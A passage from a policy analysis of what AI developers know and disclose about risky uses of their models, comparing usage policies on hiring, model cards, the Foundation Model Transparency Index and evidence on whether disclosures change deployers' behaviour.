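Emotional reliance is the risk most likely to have surprised developers. Overreliance and loss of agency together make up 0.6% of developers' risk mentions, compared with 7% of academic researchers'. In the four-country study, conversations that attach something personal to a concrete request grew over three years to a fifth or more of use. Most of these conversations are presumably harmless, and some help people. But claims like the one against Character Technologies arise from such conversations, and few model cards would have led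 anyone to test for emotional reliance. Even so, the researchers' lists were public, so a court that asks what a reasonable developer *should* have expected would probably give little weight to developers' failure to mention the risk.

### After the first report

Monitoring weakens a developer's claim of ignorance in stages. Before release, a developer can sometimes truthfully say that it had no evidence of a use. Once its usage report shows that people bring medical questions to its model every weekend, neither the developer nor competitors who can read the report can say this about medical uses in general. If an employee then checks a flag, the developer also knows about a particular customer. Under a statute that requires actual knowledge, such as Colorado's, the outcome may depend on that check.

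Neither step gives the developer a violation rate, because its records still contain nothing after the score. Monitoring does give the developer a reason to test, and once a report shows that a regulated use is common, not testing that use looks deliberate.

The developer also chooses what to look for in its own records. A company that sorts conversations into "writing" and "practical guidance" will know less about hiring uses than one that asks about hiring directly, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it avoided the question deliberately. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold the data on real use and that their published analyses often answer their own questions. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies and ran the data collection for them. If one of these groups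 asked how often employers use Claude to reject applicants, Anthropic would learn the answer too.

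## What developers disclose, and how transparency indices score it

Most of what a developer learns from its usage records stays inside the company. A recruitment-software firm choosing a model has to rely on what the developer publishes, mainly usage policies, licences, terms of service and model cards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all name employment as a sensitive area in their policies and require human involvement in employment decisions. None of the three policies includes an estimate of how likely the model is to treat applicants unlawfully, with or without that involvement. Since 2023, a group of academics has scored developers on how much they disclose, but a high score is weak evidence that an employer could use the disclosures to obey the law.

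### Rules for hiring in five documents

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It lists eleven "high-risk areas", including credit, insurance, housing and employment, and counts "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" as employment. In these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change the AI's recommendation must review it before it becomes a decision. The user must also tell the affected person that AI was involved.

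The rules apply to API customers, people who use Claude through a cloud company, and the end users of other firms' products, so they would bind both the recruitment firm and the employer in the running example. The employer breaks the first rule because nobody reviews its rejections, and the second if its rejection email doesn't mention AI.

Anthropic exempts some related work, such as internal summaries that aren't the recommendation itself, and the application of a fixed rule when the model doesn't judge the individual. The employer's cut-off of 6 is a fixed rule, but the model exercised judgement when it gave the applicant a 5, so the exemption doesn't apply. Anthropic also waives human review for a few decisions that are wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. Hiring isn't among them, so somebody must review the successful candidates too.

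These rules were narrower in August 2025, when Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited them to consumer-facing output and excluded dealings between businesses. A recruitment firm that sold only to employers could reasonably have thought itself exempt then, but it could not reasonably think so under the current wording.

The equivalent rule in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, is shorter. It forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in twelve areas, including employment. The rule doesn't define the review or require anyone to tell the applicant about the AI. Two of the areas, migration and "product safety components", are unusual concerns for a company that sells a chatbot. OpenAI most likely included them because the EU's AI Act treats many systems in both areas as high-risk. OpenAI also bans inferring people's emotions at work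 or school, except for medical or safety reasons, and this closely follows one of the Act's bans.

OpenAI's lawyers have evidently done much work on which laws apply to which uses, but the policy lists only the sensitive uses, not the laws. A recruitment firm can learn from it that hiring is sensitive, but has to find out for itself which laws make it so. A rule in OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* is even less useful, because it forbids using ChatGPT Agent for regulated activities "without following applicable laws and rules", which the law already requires.

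Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains". Employment is the first of its seven examples of such domains. Supervision is a looser standard than review. An employer could argue that a manager who looks at a hiring tool's weekly totals is supervising it, but couldn't plausibly claim that the manager reviews each rejection.

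Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has different rules for its chat service and its downloadable models. Under the *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), the chat service is for personal learning, research, daily life and entertainment. Users must not directly use its output to make important decisions about a person's job, credit, housing or medical treatment, among other things. The licence for the open-weight model Kimi K3, published on the *Kimi-K3* page, restricts what people may use the model for only by requiring them to comply with applicable laws and regulations. Its commercial terms are much more specific. For example, a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model as a service.

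| Document | Sensitive fields listed | Rule for rejecting job applicants | Specific laws named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | 11 | A qualified person reviews first, and the applicant learns that AI was used | None |
| OpenAI's usage policies | 12 | Human review | None |
| Google's prohibited use policy | 7, as examples | Human supervision | None |
| Moonshot's chat terms | 7, as examples | No direct use of output to make the decision | Chinese rules on cybersecurity and on labelling AI content |
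| Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence | None | Obey applicable law | None |

Four of the five documents list regulated fields, while the Kimi K3 licence refers only to "applicable laws". Only one document names specific laws, and it does so for reasons unrelated to hiring. None of the five gives a measured risk for any use.

### The condition without the risk

A conditional risk statement must describe the use and give the probability of a violation. These policies provide only part of the description, such as whether a person must check the output. Under REACH, a chemical supplier that tells customers to wear masks has normally first compared the customers' exposure with a safe limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give no comparable figure for how much human review reduces the risk of unlawful discrimination.

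Requiring human review may not reduce this risk much. A recruiter who checks one rejected CV at a time sees a believable score and reasons, and Karvonen and Marks found that such reasons can hide the effect of a name. A conscientious recruiter could approve every such rejection and still comply fully with the usage policy. The requirement should work better for errors that are visible in a single case, such as a model overlooking a qualification.

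The policies show that developers foresaw this class of use. A company that forbids people to reject job candidates without human review can't later claim that candidate screening was unforeseeable. Its list of restricted uses may also reflect what it has observed. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says that the company regularly updates its policy to reflect "new insights into how our models are being used".

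Colorado's 2026 Act ties a developer's liability to the uses it intended, marketed or contracted for. A developer that lets customers use its model for hiring under certain conditions may therefore be more exposed to liability when a customer follows those conditions than when it breaks them. An employer that rejects applicants automatically breaches Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic could argue that it never contracted for that use. If the employer has a qualified person review each rejection and the results are still discriminatory, an applicant's lawyer could argue that the contract expressly allowed the use.

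The three American policies allow use in hiring with human review, so they probably don't qualify a chatbot for Colorado's exemption or keep it from counting as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. Moonshot's chat terms come closer to a ban, although the word "directly" leaves room for indirect use. A developer could avoid both problems by banning all use in hiring, but employers would then get no guidance on how to use the model for hiring more safely.

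### When OpenAI asked what its customers were building

OpenAI used to require its API customers to submit their applications for review and wait for approval. The changelog at the end of its usage policies shows that OpenAI added detailed requirements case by case in March 2021 and later had a list of uses it would almost always approve. In October 2022, it let customers go ahead without waiting for approval. On November 9, 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped requiring them to register their applications at all and said it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods.

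For a while, then, OpenAI could have listed the companies building hiring tools on its model. Colorado's exemption for component makers now depends on that kind of knowledge about particular products. OpenAI may well have had good reasons to stop reviewing every application, since review becomes very expensive when thousands of companies want access, and most of their products carry little legal risk.

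However, a developer can ask about some uses without reviewing all of them. OpenAI still requires approval before anyone uses its models for national security or law enforcement, and before a platform gives third parties direct access to them. It exempts companies that only build a model into their own application, including the recruitment firm. OpenAI could ask those companies to register if their product makes decisions in one of its twelve sensitive areas. A short registration form would give it better information about hiring than an error-prone classifier.

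### One open model and three companies

Developers of open-weight models can't register their users so easily, so the documents that come with the download matter more. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes the model's architecture in detail and compares its benchmark results with those of several competitors. The model scored 44.2 in legal research and 54.4 in work as a financial agent. The card has no section on intended uses, unsuitable uses or limitations. Publishing the legal research score suggests that Moonshot expects some lawyers to use the model, because a company doesn't usually advertise such results unless it hopes to interest lawyers. But a law firm can't tell from a score of 44.2 which mistakes the model makes or whether any of them would breach a professional duty.

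Other companies that offer the same model publish their own documents. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026) adds a sentence on uses, including software engineering, "agentic knowledge work" and document understanding. It lists the size of the training data and Moonshot's collection method as "undisclosed". NVIDIA tells integrators they need to test the model further on data from their own use case and should make sure it meets their industry's requirements. Databricks, which resells access, warns customers in its *Kimi Model Terms* that the models "are not intended to satisfy" their legal or regulatory obligations.

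This advice is sensible, and NVIDIA is right that nobody else can test the finished product. But a recruitment firm that reads all three companies' documents learns only that it must obey the law and do its own testing. Nobody has told it how Kimi K3 scores CVs, although any of the three companies could have run a mock hiring test.

The EU's Model Documentation Form wouldn't necessarily fill this gap. It includes an item on the model's intended tasks, but a developer could probably complete it with a sentence as general as NVIDIA's. Developers also owe the documentation to integrators, not the public, so outsiders can't easily compare what different developers write.

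The contracts also determine who bears the losses. Moonshot provides Kimi K3 "as is", accepts no liability for any claim, and disclaims every warranty, including fitness for a particular purpose. In US sales law, the fitness warranty normally arises when a seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. A disclaimer removes this warranty even if the seller foresaw the use. Users of Moonshot's chat service must bear third-party claims that arise from their own breach of the terms and compensate the company for its losses, including legal fees and fines.

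These clauses don't bind a rejected applicant, who never agreed to them. They mainly affect who ultimately pays, and Colorado's 2026 Act limits even that effect.

### Why people leave things out of model cards

Some model cards have gaps because the people writing them don't know what to include. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people in the US and EU who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub, and analysed documents from nine of them. The interviewees were often unsure what they could measure, how much to disclose and whose job it was. Earlier studies of machine learning inside companies had mostly found that people knew what to document but lacked time or support.

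Several developers chose what to report by how easy it was to measure. One tested an image model for bias with a popular benchmark because it was simple to run and others had used it. He didn't test for hallucinations, partly because he rarely saw companies report them. Another called bias and toxicity "way too hard" to document, since they depend on culture and place. The difficulty is real, but it also gives developers an excuse to leave out the information a recruitment firm needs most.

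Developers also doubted that anyone read the difficult sections. Two who had written carefully about ethical considerations said they got little or no useful response from users. A third said that people skip the documentation and ask for recommendations on Discord, a chat platform.

Legal and commercial worries had a more direct effect. Some participants gave the size of a training dataset but withheld details that might reveal copyright violations. One feared that competitors would use his company's data, and another needed a vice-president's approval to publish a dataset. When Tang and colleagues asked one developer why his card didn't describe limitations in detail, he asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. These accounts support Ramakrishnan's concern that liability can discourage disclosure, though the clearest examples involve copyright in training data rather than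 discrimination in how models are used.

The participants disagreed about who should document bias, context-specific risks, and intended and unintended uses. Some thought the company that trained the original model should do it, and others thought whoever deployed the model should. In hiring, the developer may expect the recruitment firm to describe the risk of discrimination, while the firm assumes the developer already has.

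Seventeen interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. Only two participants had trained foundation models, which are large models that others build on, and most of the rest had fine-tuned someone else's. The study is therefore better evidence about integrators and small developers than about OpenAI or Google, which employ lawyers and policy staff to write their documents. But it helps explain why Rao and colleagues found so few model cards with a real section on risks.

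### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure how much large developers disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe the third edition, for which they contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on one flagship model. A company can earn up to 100 points, one for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a satisfactory answer.

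In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and the developer's tests. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as distribution, use, policies and accountability.

Researchers at Stanford CRFM ask each company to submit a report on the indicators, score it, then discuss the score with the company, which can clarify its practices or disclose more. If a company they want to score doesn't submit a report, they write one from public sources. According to *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own reports in 2025, and the researchers wrote reports for Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They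 used an AI agent to find documents they had missed, and checked everything it found.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed six things that no other company did. Writer and AI21 Labs came next. A middle group of seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Five of the middle group belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

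### Averages of 37, 58 and 41

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Source of information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports | Original 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies submitted 7 reports, researchers wrote 6 | Revised 100 |

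The average scores rose in the second edition and fell sharply in the third, but the scoring changed each time, so these shifts don't measure the companies' openness alone. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the first edition's indicators but let companies earn points by publishing information in the reports they submitted. The 2025 edition, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented as showing a decline, replaced or merged many indicators, added new ones on topics such as data acquisition and usage, and demanded more detail for some of the old ones. A company that published the same documents in 2024 and 2025 could therefore lose points.

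The set of companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists scores of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney, the four newcomers. All 13 companies averaged 40.69, for a total of 529 points. Without the newcomers' 86 points, the other nine had 443, an average of about 49. The newcomers therefore account for roughly 8 of the 17 points by which the average fell. The remaining 9 points still don't measure change within the same group of companies, because five of those scored in 2024 were missing in 2025.

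Some of the decline is probably due to companies disclosing less. Among the companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6, and IBM and Writer gained. Harder indicators alone would probably not have affected companies so differently. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, since companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. The clearest evidence is that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, which no change in the scoring can explain.

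There seems to have been no fourth edition by early December 2026. The models scored in 2025 included OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, so the scores are a poor guide to what these companies disclose about the models they sell now.

### The indicators closest to legal risk

Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with whether a use breaks the law. The rest can be sorted by what a developer or employer would need to know.

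| What somebody needs to know | Related indicators in 2025 |
|---|---|
| How common a use is | Amount of usage, classification of usage data, geographic statistics, consumer and enterprise shares |
| Which rules the developer sets | Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses, permitted and prohibited users, regional policy variations |
| How the model behaves | Risks evaluation, external reproducibility of that evaluation, external risk evaluation |
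| What went wrong afterwards | Misuse incident reporting, how and how often the developer enforces its acceptable use policy, user feedback |

Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about topics including usage data, the economic effects of use, training data and computing power. This matches the gaps in the usage reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about use since then and might score higher today. But the usage indicator requires a representative, anonymised dataset that sorts queries into categories, and a developer could presumably meet that requirement with categories too broad to show that a model is used to screen applicants.

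The indicators on enforcement would help because a rule that requires human review in hiring means little if the developer never checks whether customers follow it. If developers published how many customers they had warned or suspended for making decisions about people without human review, a regulator could tell whether developers enforce the rule.

No indicator covers whether a developer has tested its model in a regulated use such as hiring, or has estimated how often such a use breaks the law. One indicator is for an assessment of the model's benefits, and another is for incidents of misuse. Neither clearly covers an employer that uses a hiring tool exactly as the recruitment firm intended and still discriminates.

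### What a point is worth

The researchers give every indicator equal weight, so a developer gets one point for disclosing how much water it used in training and one for explaining which uses it permits. A company could earn all 64 points for resources and the model itself, disclose nothing about what happens after release, and still score well above the average of 41. Its disclosures would be of limited help to an employer that wants to know what it may do with the model.

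A developer can also earn a point for a disclosure that is inaccurate or that shows its model to be unfair. Suppose one developer publishes a careful test in which its model scores some groups of applicants lower, and another publishes a superficial test that finds no gap. Both have evaluated a risk and disclosed the result, so both could earn the same point. The recruitment firm would learn far more from the first developer, but if it looked only at the results, it might well buy from the second.

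Wan and colleagues have partly anticipated this objection. Developers score on separate indicators if they publish enough code and prompts for others to repeat their tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards, and if they name outside evaluators. Outsiders who can repeat a superficial test can show its weaknesses. Wan and colleagues also criticise the tests that companies publish, because many come with too little detail to repeat, and no company adequately reports how far its training data overlap with the data used to test the model. They say they made several indicators harder to satisfy in 2025 so that the disclosures would be more useful.

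More broadly, the index's creators argue that somebody has to measure disclosure before policymakers, journalists, customers or investors can demand more of it. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, one of them, Rishi Bommasani, said in 2023 that he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve. The second edition provides decent evidence that it did. On average, companies made new information public for 16.6 indicators, and every company scored in both years published something new. For three of them, the new information earned roughly half of their points. Several companies explained how their usage policies work and how they enforce them, which is directly relevant to customers.

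Other new disclosures took less effort, for example when companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data. The effect also depended on companies' willingness to take part, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This suggests that a public score can prompt a company to disclose information once but gives it little reason to keep doing so. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics companies are most secretive about, and think governments should consider intervening.

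Developers may disclose more when their customers ask questions. The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, which often have lawyers who want answers before the business signs a contract. A recruitment firm with enough bargaining power could ask a developer for results from testing its model on hiring tasks. If the firm got them under a confidentiality agreement, it would be much better informed, but the developer's score wouldn't change because the index counts only what a company makes public.

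## Whether disclosure changes what deployers do

Suppose a developer gives the recruitment firm its test results on CV scoring and warns it against rejecting applicants automatically. The firm could redesign its product or change nothing. No published study seems to have tracked which of these real companies do. Researchers have measured whether model cards increase downloads, whether documentation helps engineers notice problems, and whether software projects keep a model's licence terms, but not whether disclosure makes deployers more likely to obey the law. Better evidence on chemicals and prescription drugs suggests that professionals do respond to some warnings, but that they more readily stop using a product than take the recommended precautions.

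### Five steps between a warning and a hiring decision

A warning about CV scoring helps the applicant who scored 5 only if the recruitment firm or the employer gets through five steps:

1. It finds the warning.
2. It reads it.
3. It understands what the warning means for its own product or decisions.
4. It can do something about it.
5. It has a reason to.

A company that rents the model through a cloud provider may never open the developer's documents. Even an employer that understands the problem may be unable to fix it, because the recruitment firm wrote the instruction. The recruitment firm could fix it, but it may lose sales by adding a human check if its customers pay for instant rejections.

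If 80% of companies get through each of the five steps, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, act on the warning. If every company gets through the first four steps but only 10% have a reason to act, better wording cannot raise the total above 10%. Studying one step therefore reveals little about how many companies act on a warning, and the experiments on AI documentation mostly cover the first three steps.

### Downloads before and after a new model card

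Most people who download a model can find some documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only about 43% had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The cards often lacked the information a recruitment firm needs about limitations and unsuitable uses. A section on limitations appeared in 17.4% of the cards, rising to 39% among the hundred most downloaded models. Of the sections on uses, 8.1% discussed improper or unsuitable ones.

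Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for them, averaging about 600 words. The team uploaded the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. For comparison, they tracked 92 similar models whose documentation they left alone. The estimated effect is the difference between two changes:

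effect = change with new cards − change without new cards

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch, but this is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads. The second batch also contained only 16 models. The researchers measured each model's downloads relative to its own earlier level, so one or two models that suddenly became popular could have raised the average a lot. They acknowledge that the sample was small and say that larger randomised studies would be worthwhile.

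Even a reliable 29% increase in downloads would be hard to interpret. A new card might attract users because it explains how to run the model, even if nobody reads the limitations. A good warning should sometimes reduce downloads. If a card persuades ten employers not to screen applicants with a model but attracts thirty hobbyists, downloads rise overall, and the card's most useful effect doesn't show in the count.

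### Twenty-three engineers and a jewellery chain

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether engineers read datasheets and understand what they imply. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains, how it was collected and what it is suitable for. Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to identify repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior". Boyd deliberately chose training photographs that showed mostly white people (89%) and mostly men (71%).

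Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. It disclosed the imbalance and that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to this use. Ten of the eleven opened it without being prompted, which surprised Boyd. Three of them remarked on its length and moved on to something else, but all three came back when they had questions about the data.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before anyone asked, compared with four of the 12 without one. The difference is promising, but the sample is very small. If the datasheet had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. The recordings add some support, because four of the seven noticed their first problem while reading the datasheet. One engineer, who read the whole datasheet, joked that much of it didn't matter for the task, but then began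 to feel uncomfortable after reading that nobody had analysed the impact on the people in the photographs.

Boyd then interviewed the engineers and eventually asked directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named at least one, and so had ten of the 11 with one. The remaining engineer had never opened the datasheet. Most of them evidently knew enough to see the problem and needed only a reason to think about it. A developer could easily give the recruitment firm such a reason by asking, when the firm opens an API account, whether its product rejects people. Boyd warns that engineers may start answering "no" out of habit to a question they see at every meeting, and suggests asking at irregular intervals.

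The engineers who noticed the problem disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, some wanted equal numbers from each group, and others wanted to match the US population. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, though one of them had second thoughts because facial features differ too. Four engineers, all with datasheets, considered finding a different dataset. A recruitment firm would also have to choose a remedy. Removing names from CVs might not be enough, because Karvonen and Marks found that models can infer race from other details.

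Boyd's engineers were volunteers in an hour-long session, eight of them were students, and none had a manager waiting for the product. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about race and policing. One engineer said, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job." The experiment could not test whether the engineers would have spoken up at work.

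In the RiskRAG experiment, developers, designers and media professionals chose models more carefully when they had better risk reports. This experiment has the same limitation, since participants made their choices in a study and those choices had no consequences outside it.

### CLIP and the rule against deploying it

Deployers can also widely ignore a restriction that a developer has clearly disclosed. In January 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP puts every deployed use out of scope, whether commercial or not, and rules out surveillance and facial recognition however well the model performs. The company explained that each task needed its own tests because CLIP's performance varied with the categories a user asked it to choose between. OpenAI's paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language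 Supervision* (2021) had already predicted that CLIP could make niche surveillance tools easier to build, because their makers would no longer need training data.

People built CLIP into other systems anyway:

- Its largest version became the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that interprets the user's text, according to Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1*.
- The creators of LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, used CLIP to select the images. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) points out that OpenAI arguably never intended such a use.
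- The design software company Figma runs its search on a version of CLIP, according to sysdesign-wiki, a site that summarises how companies build their systems.

The page that states OpenAI's restriction also shows 6.4 million downloads in the previous month, and another capture of the Hugging Face listing shows 28.8 million. Software often downloads the same model repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of users, but research alone is unlikely to account for that many downloads.

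Developers who copy a restriction don't necessarily follow it, either. LAION, the group behind the image collection, released a similar model. Its Hugging Face card, *CLIP ViT g 14 laion2B s12B b42K*, lists suggested downstream uses and, a little further down, repeats OpenAI's ban on deployed uses almost word for word.

The simplest explanation is that the restriction had no legal force. OpenAI released CLIP under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and the hosting company Replicate tells customers they can therefore use it in commercial projects. The companies that deployed CLIP may have gone against the advice in OpenAI's model card, but they didn't break the licence, and a company's lawyer who compared the two documents would probably reach the same conclusion.

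Some deployers may even have followed the reasoning behind the advice. Figma reportedly trained CLIP further on its own kind of material, once for whole designs and once for their components, and someone there presumably checked whether the search worked. Searching for a drawing of a button also has very little to do with surveillance. Yet OpenAI's card contained almost the same advice for Figma as for a maker of surveillance cameras, and a company with a harmless use will quickly learn to ignore a warning like that. A chemical supplier's exposure scenario is more useful because it lists the conditions under which customers may use the chemical.

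The CLIP case is good evidence that a blanket restriction without legal force doesn't stop deployment. We can learn little from it about violations, since nothing suggests that Stable Diffusion's text component or Figma's search broke the law merely by using CLIP. The case also weakens a possible defence for developers. A developer whose model is downloaded millions of times a month can hardly cite its model card as a reason to have expected only researchers to use it.

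### Licence terms that disappear on the way

Some developers put restrictions in the licence instead. An AI-specific licence may forbid uses such as military applications, and it usually requires anyone who builds on the model to include the same terms. The recruitment firm would then at least have a copy of the developer's rules, if everyone before it had passed them on.

Disclosure mostly doesn't change what deployers do. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced about 7,000 popular models into 136,375 software projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They checked that each project's code ran the model and didn't just mention it. Only 0.4% of the links from models with an AI-specific licence led to a project with the same kind of licence. Most projects instead used a permissive licence, which lets people do nearly anything as long as they credit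 the author.

Jewitt and colleagues classify 35.5% of the links between models and projects as licence conflicts. That figure depends heavily on the rules for deciding what conflicts with what. They ran the same links through two older sets of rules, one from the EU's licensing tool and one from an earlier study:

| Link | Jewitt and colleagues' rules | EU rules | Earlier study's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
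| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to software project | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to software project | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The older rules suit conventional software but handle the restrictions in AI-specific licences poorly, so the new figure for model-to-project links should be higher. Nearly all of the difference comes from models with AI-specific licences inside projects with permissive ones. Without these cases, the conflict rate would be about 5%.

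Despite the figure, that pattern may not always breach the licence, because many projects contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when somebody runs the program. The project's author has put a permissive licence on their own code and may never have distributed the model. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that compatibility partly depends on legal interpretation, and that a wrong licence label on either site would produce a wrong result.

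Who is legally right matters less for disclosure, however, because a company that picks up the project sees a permissive licence and may never learn that some uses of the model inside it are forbidden. This failure to pass on the restrictions is one of the easier ones to repair, since Jewitt and colleagues' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects. The study doesn't show that anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose, and developers could still ignore the restrictions even if their project kept every clause.

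### People who want the forbidden use

Better documentation does not stop users who understand a rule and intend to break it. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for producing images of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% depicted women, with no sign that any had consented. Many variants had names, tags or descriptions that suggested sexual images, although the hosting sites' terms forbid such images.

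Making such a variant takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Creators often named the variant after its subject, and Civitai's "Celebrity" tag made the variants easy to find. Hawkins and colleagues used that tag to build their dataset, so Civitai could have used it to look for violations.

The researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, so their count measures what people could easily produce. An unknown share of the resulting pictures would have been illegal, depending on the country and the picture. The count is still a fair test of what a written prohibition does by itself. The creators of these variants could find the rule and easily understand it, but without enforcement they had no reason to obey it.

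An employer whose hiring software treats applicants unfairly usually doesn't know it and wants to hire good employees, so information about the software could help. These results therefore apply more to fraud or harassment, where the user intends harm, than to hiring.

### Somebody else's job

Some people who are neither careless nor malicious see a risk and believe that someone else will deal with it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. They mostly accepted that AI could do harm, but many thought preventing it was beyond their job or their power.

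Those who made general tools placed responsibility on those further down the supply chain. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation assumed that the next engineer would know about bias, and that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". He also didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because he hadn't built it. The technical lead of a company that makes virtual reality software for defence clients worked closer to the final user, but was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers.

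In the recruitment example, the developer and the firm can each leave the testing to the other, and the employer may assume that both have done it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. Reed and colleagues add that sometimes nobody has knowingly withheld anything, because a company may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when two companies' components work together. A disclosure rule can't make a company report the risk in such cases, because nobody has discovered it.

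Keeping track of customers gets harder as a developer gains more of them. One participant in Widder and Nafus' study knew all his current clients and was confident that none did anything harmful, but he didn't expect to keep track once there were 10,000 of them. Another preferred to distribute software through a sign-up page instead of an anonymous download, because then the company knew who its customers were and could email them. A developer that finds a problem after release can then warn customers directly instead of posting a notice on a web page they might not visit.

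The interviews also show what gets engineers to act. Nearly half of the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules in their industry or company. Several mentioned reputation, and one said his company had cancelled a contract after the press reported a customer's unethical use of its software. Another engineer watched training videos for a client's software and saw that it would track garment workers, who were working from six in the morning to nine at night. She said her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. The videos showed her the actual use, which a general statement about misuse would not have done.

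Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common any of this is, and people's accounts of their responsibilities may differ from what they do. All but one of the participants were men, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released. But the pattern fits what Tang and colleagues later heard from people who write model cards, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still treats it as a basic problem with systems that companies assemble from parts.

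### Safety data sheets in the workplace

Chemical suppliers have had to send their customers safety data sheets for decades, so researchers can study how people use them at work. In *Accuracy, Comprehensibility, and Use of Material Safety Data Sheets*, Nicol and colleagues (2008) reviewed the research and found serious problems. Many sheets left out ingredients, including some known to cause cancer or allergies. Workers found the language hard to understand, and in the workplaces studied, too few knew about the sheets or used them.

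Legal duties alone haven't solved the quality problem with safety data sheets. In a 2023 project coordinated by the European Chemicals Agency, inspectors across Europe checked about 2,500 sheets and found that 35% did not comply with the rules. That was better than in earlier inspections, but these sheets, unlike model cards, have a fixed format and come from companies that know an inspector may read them.

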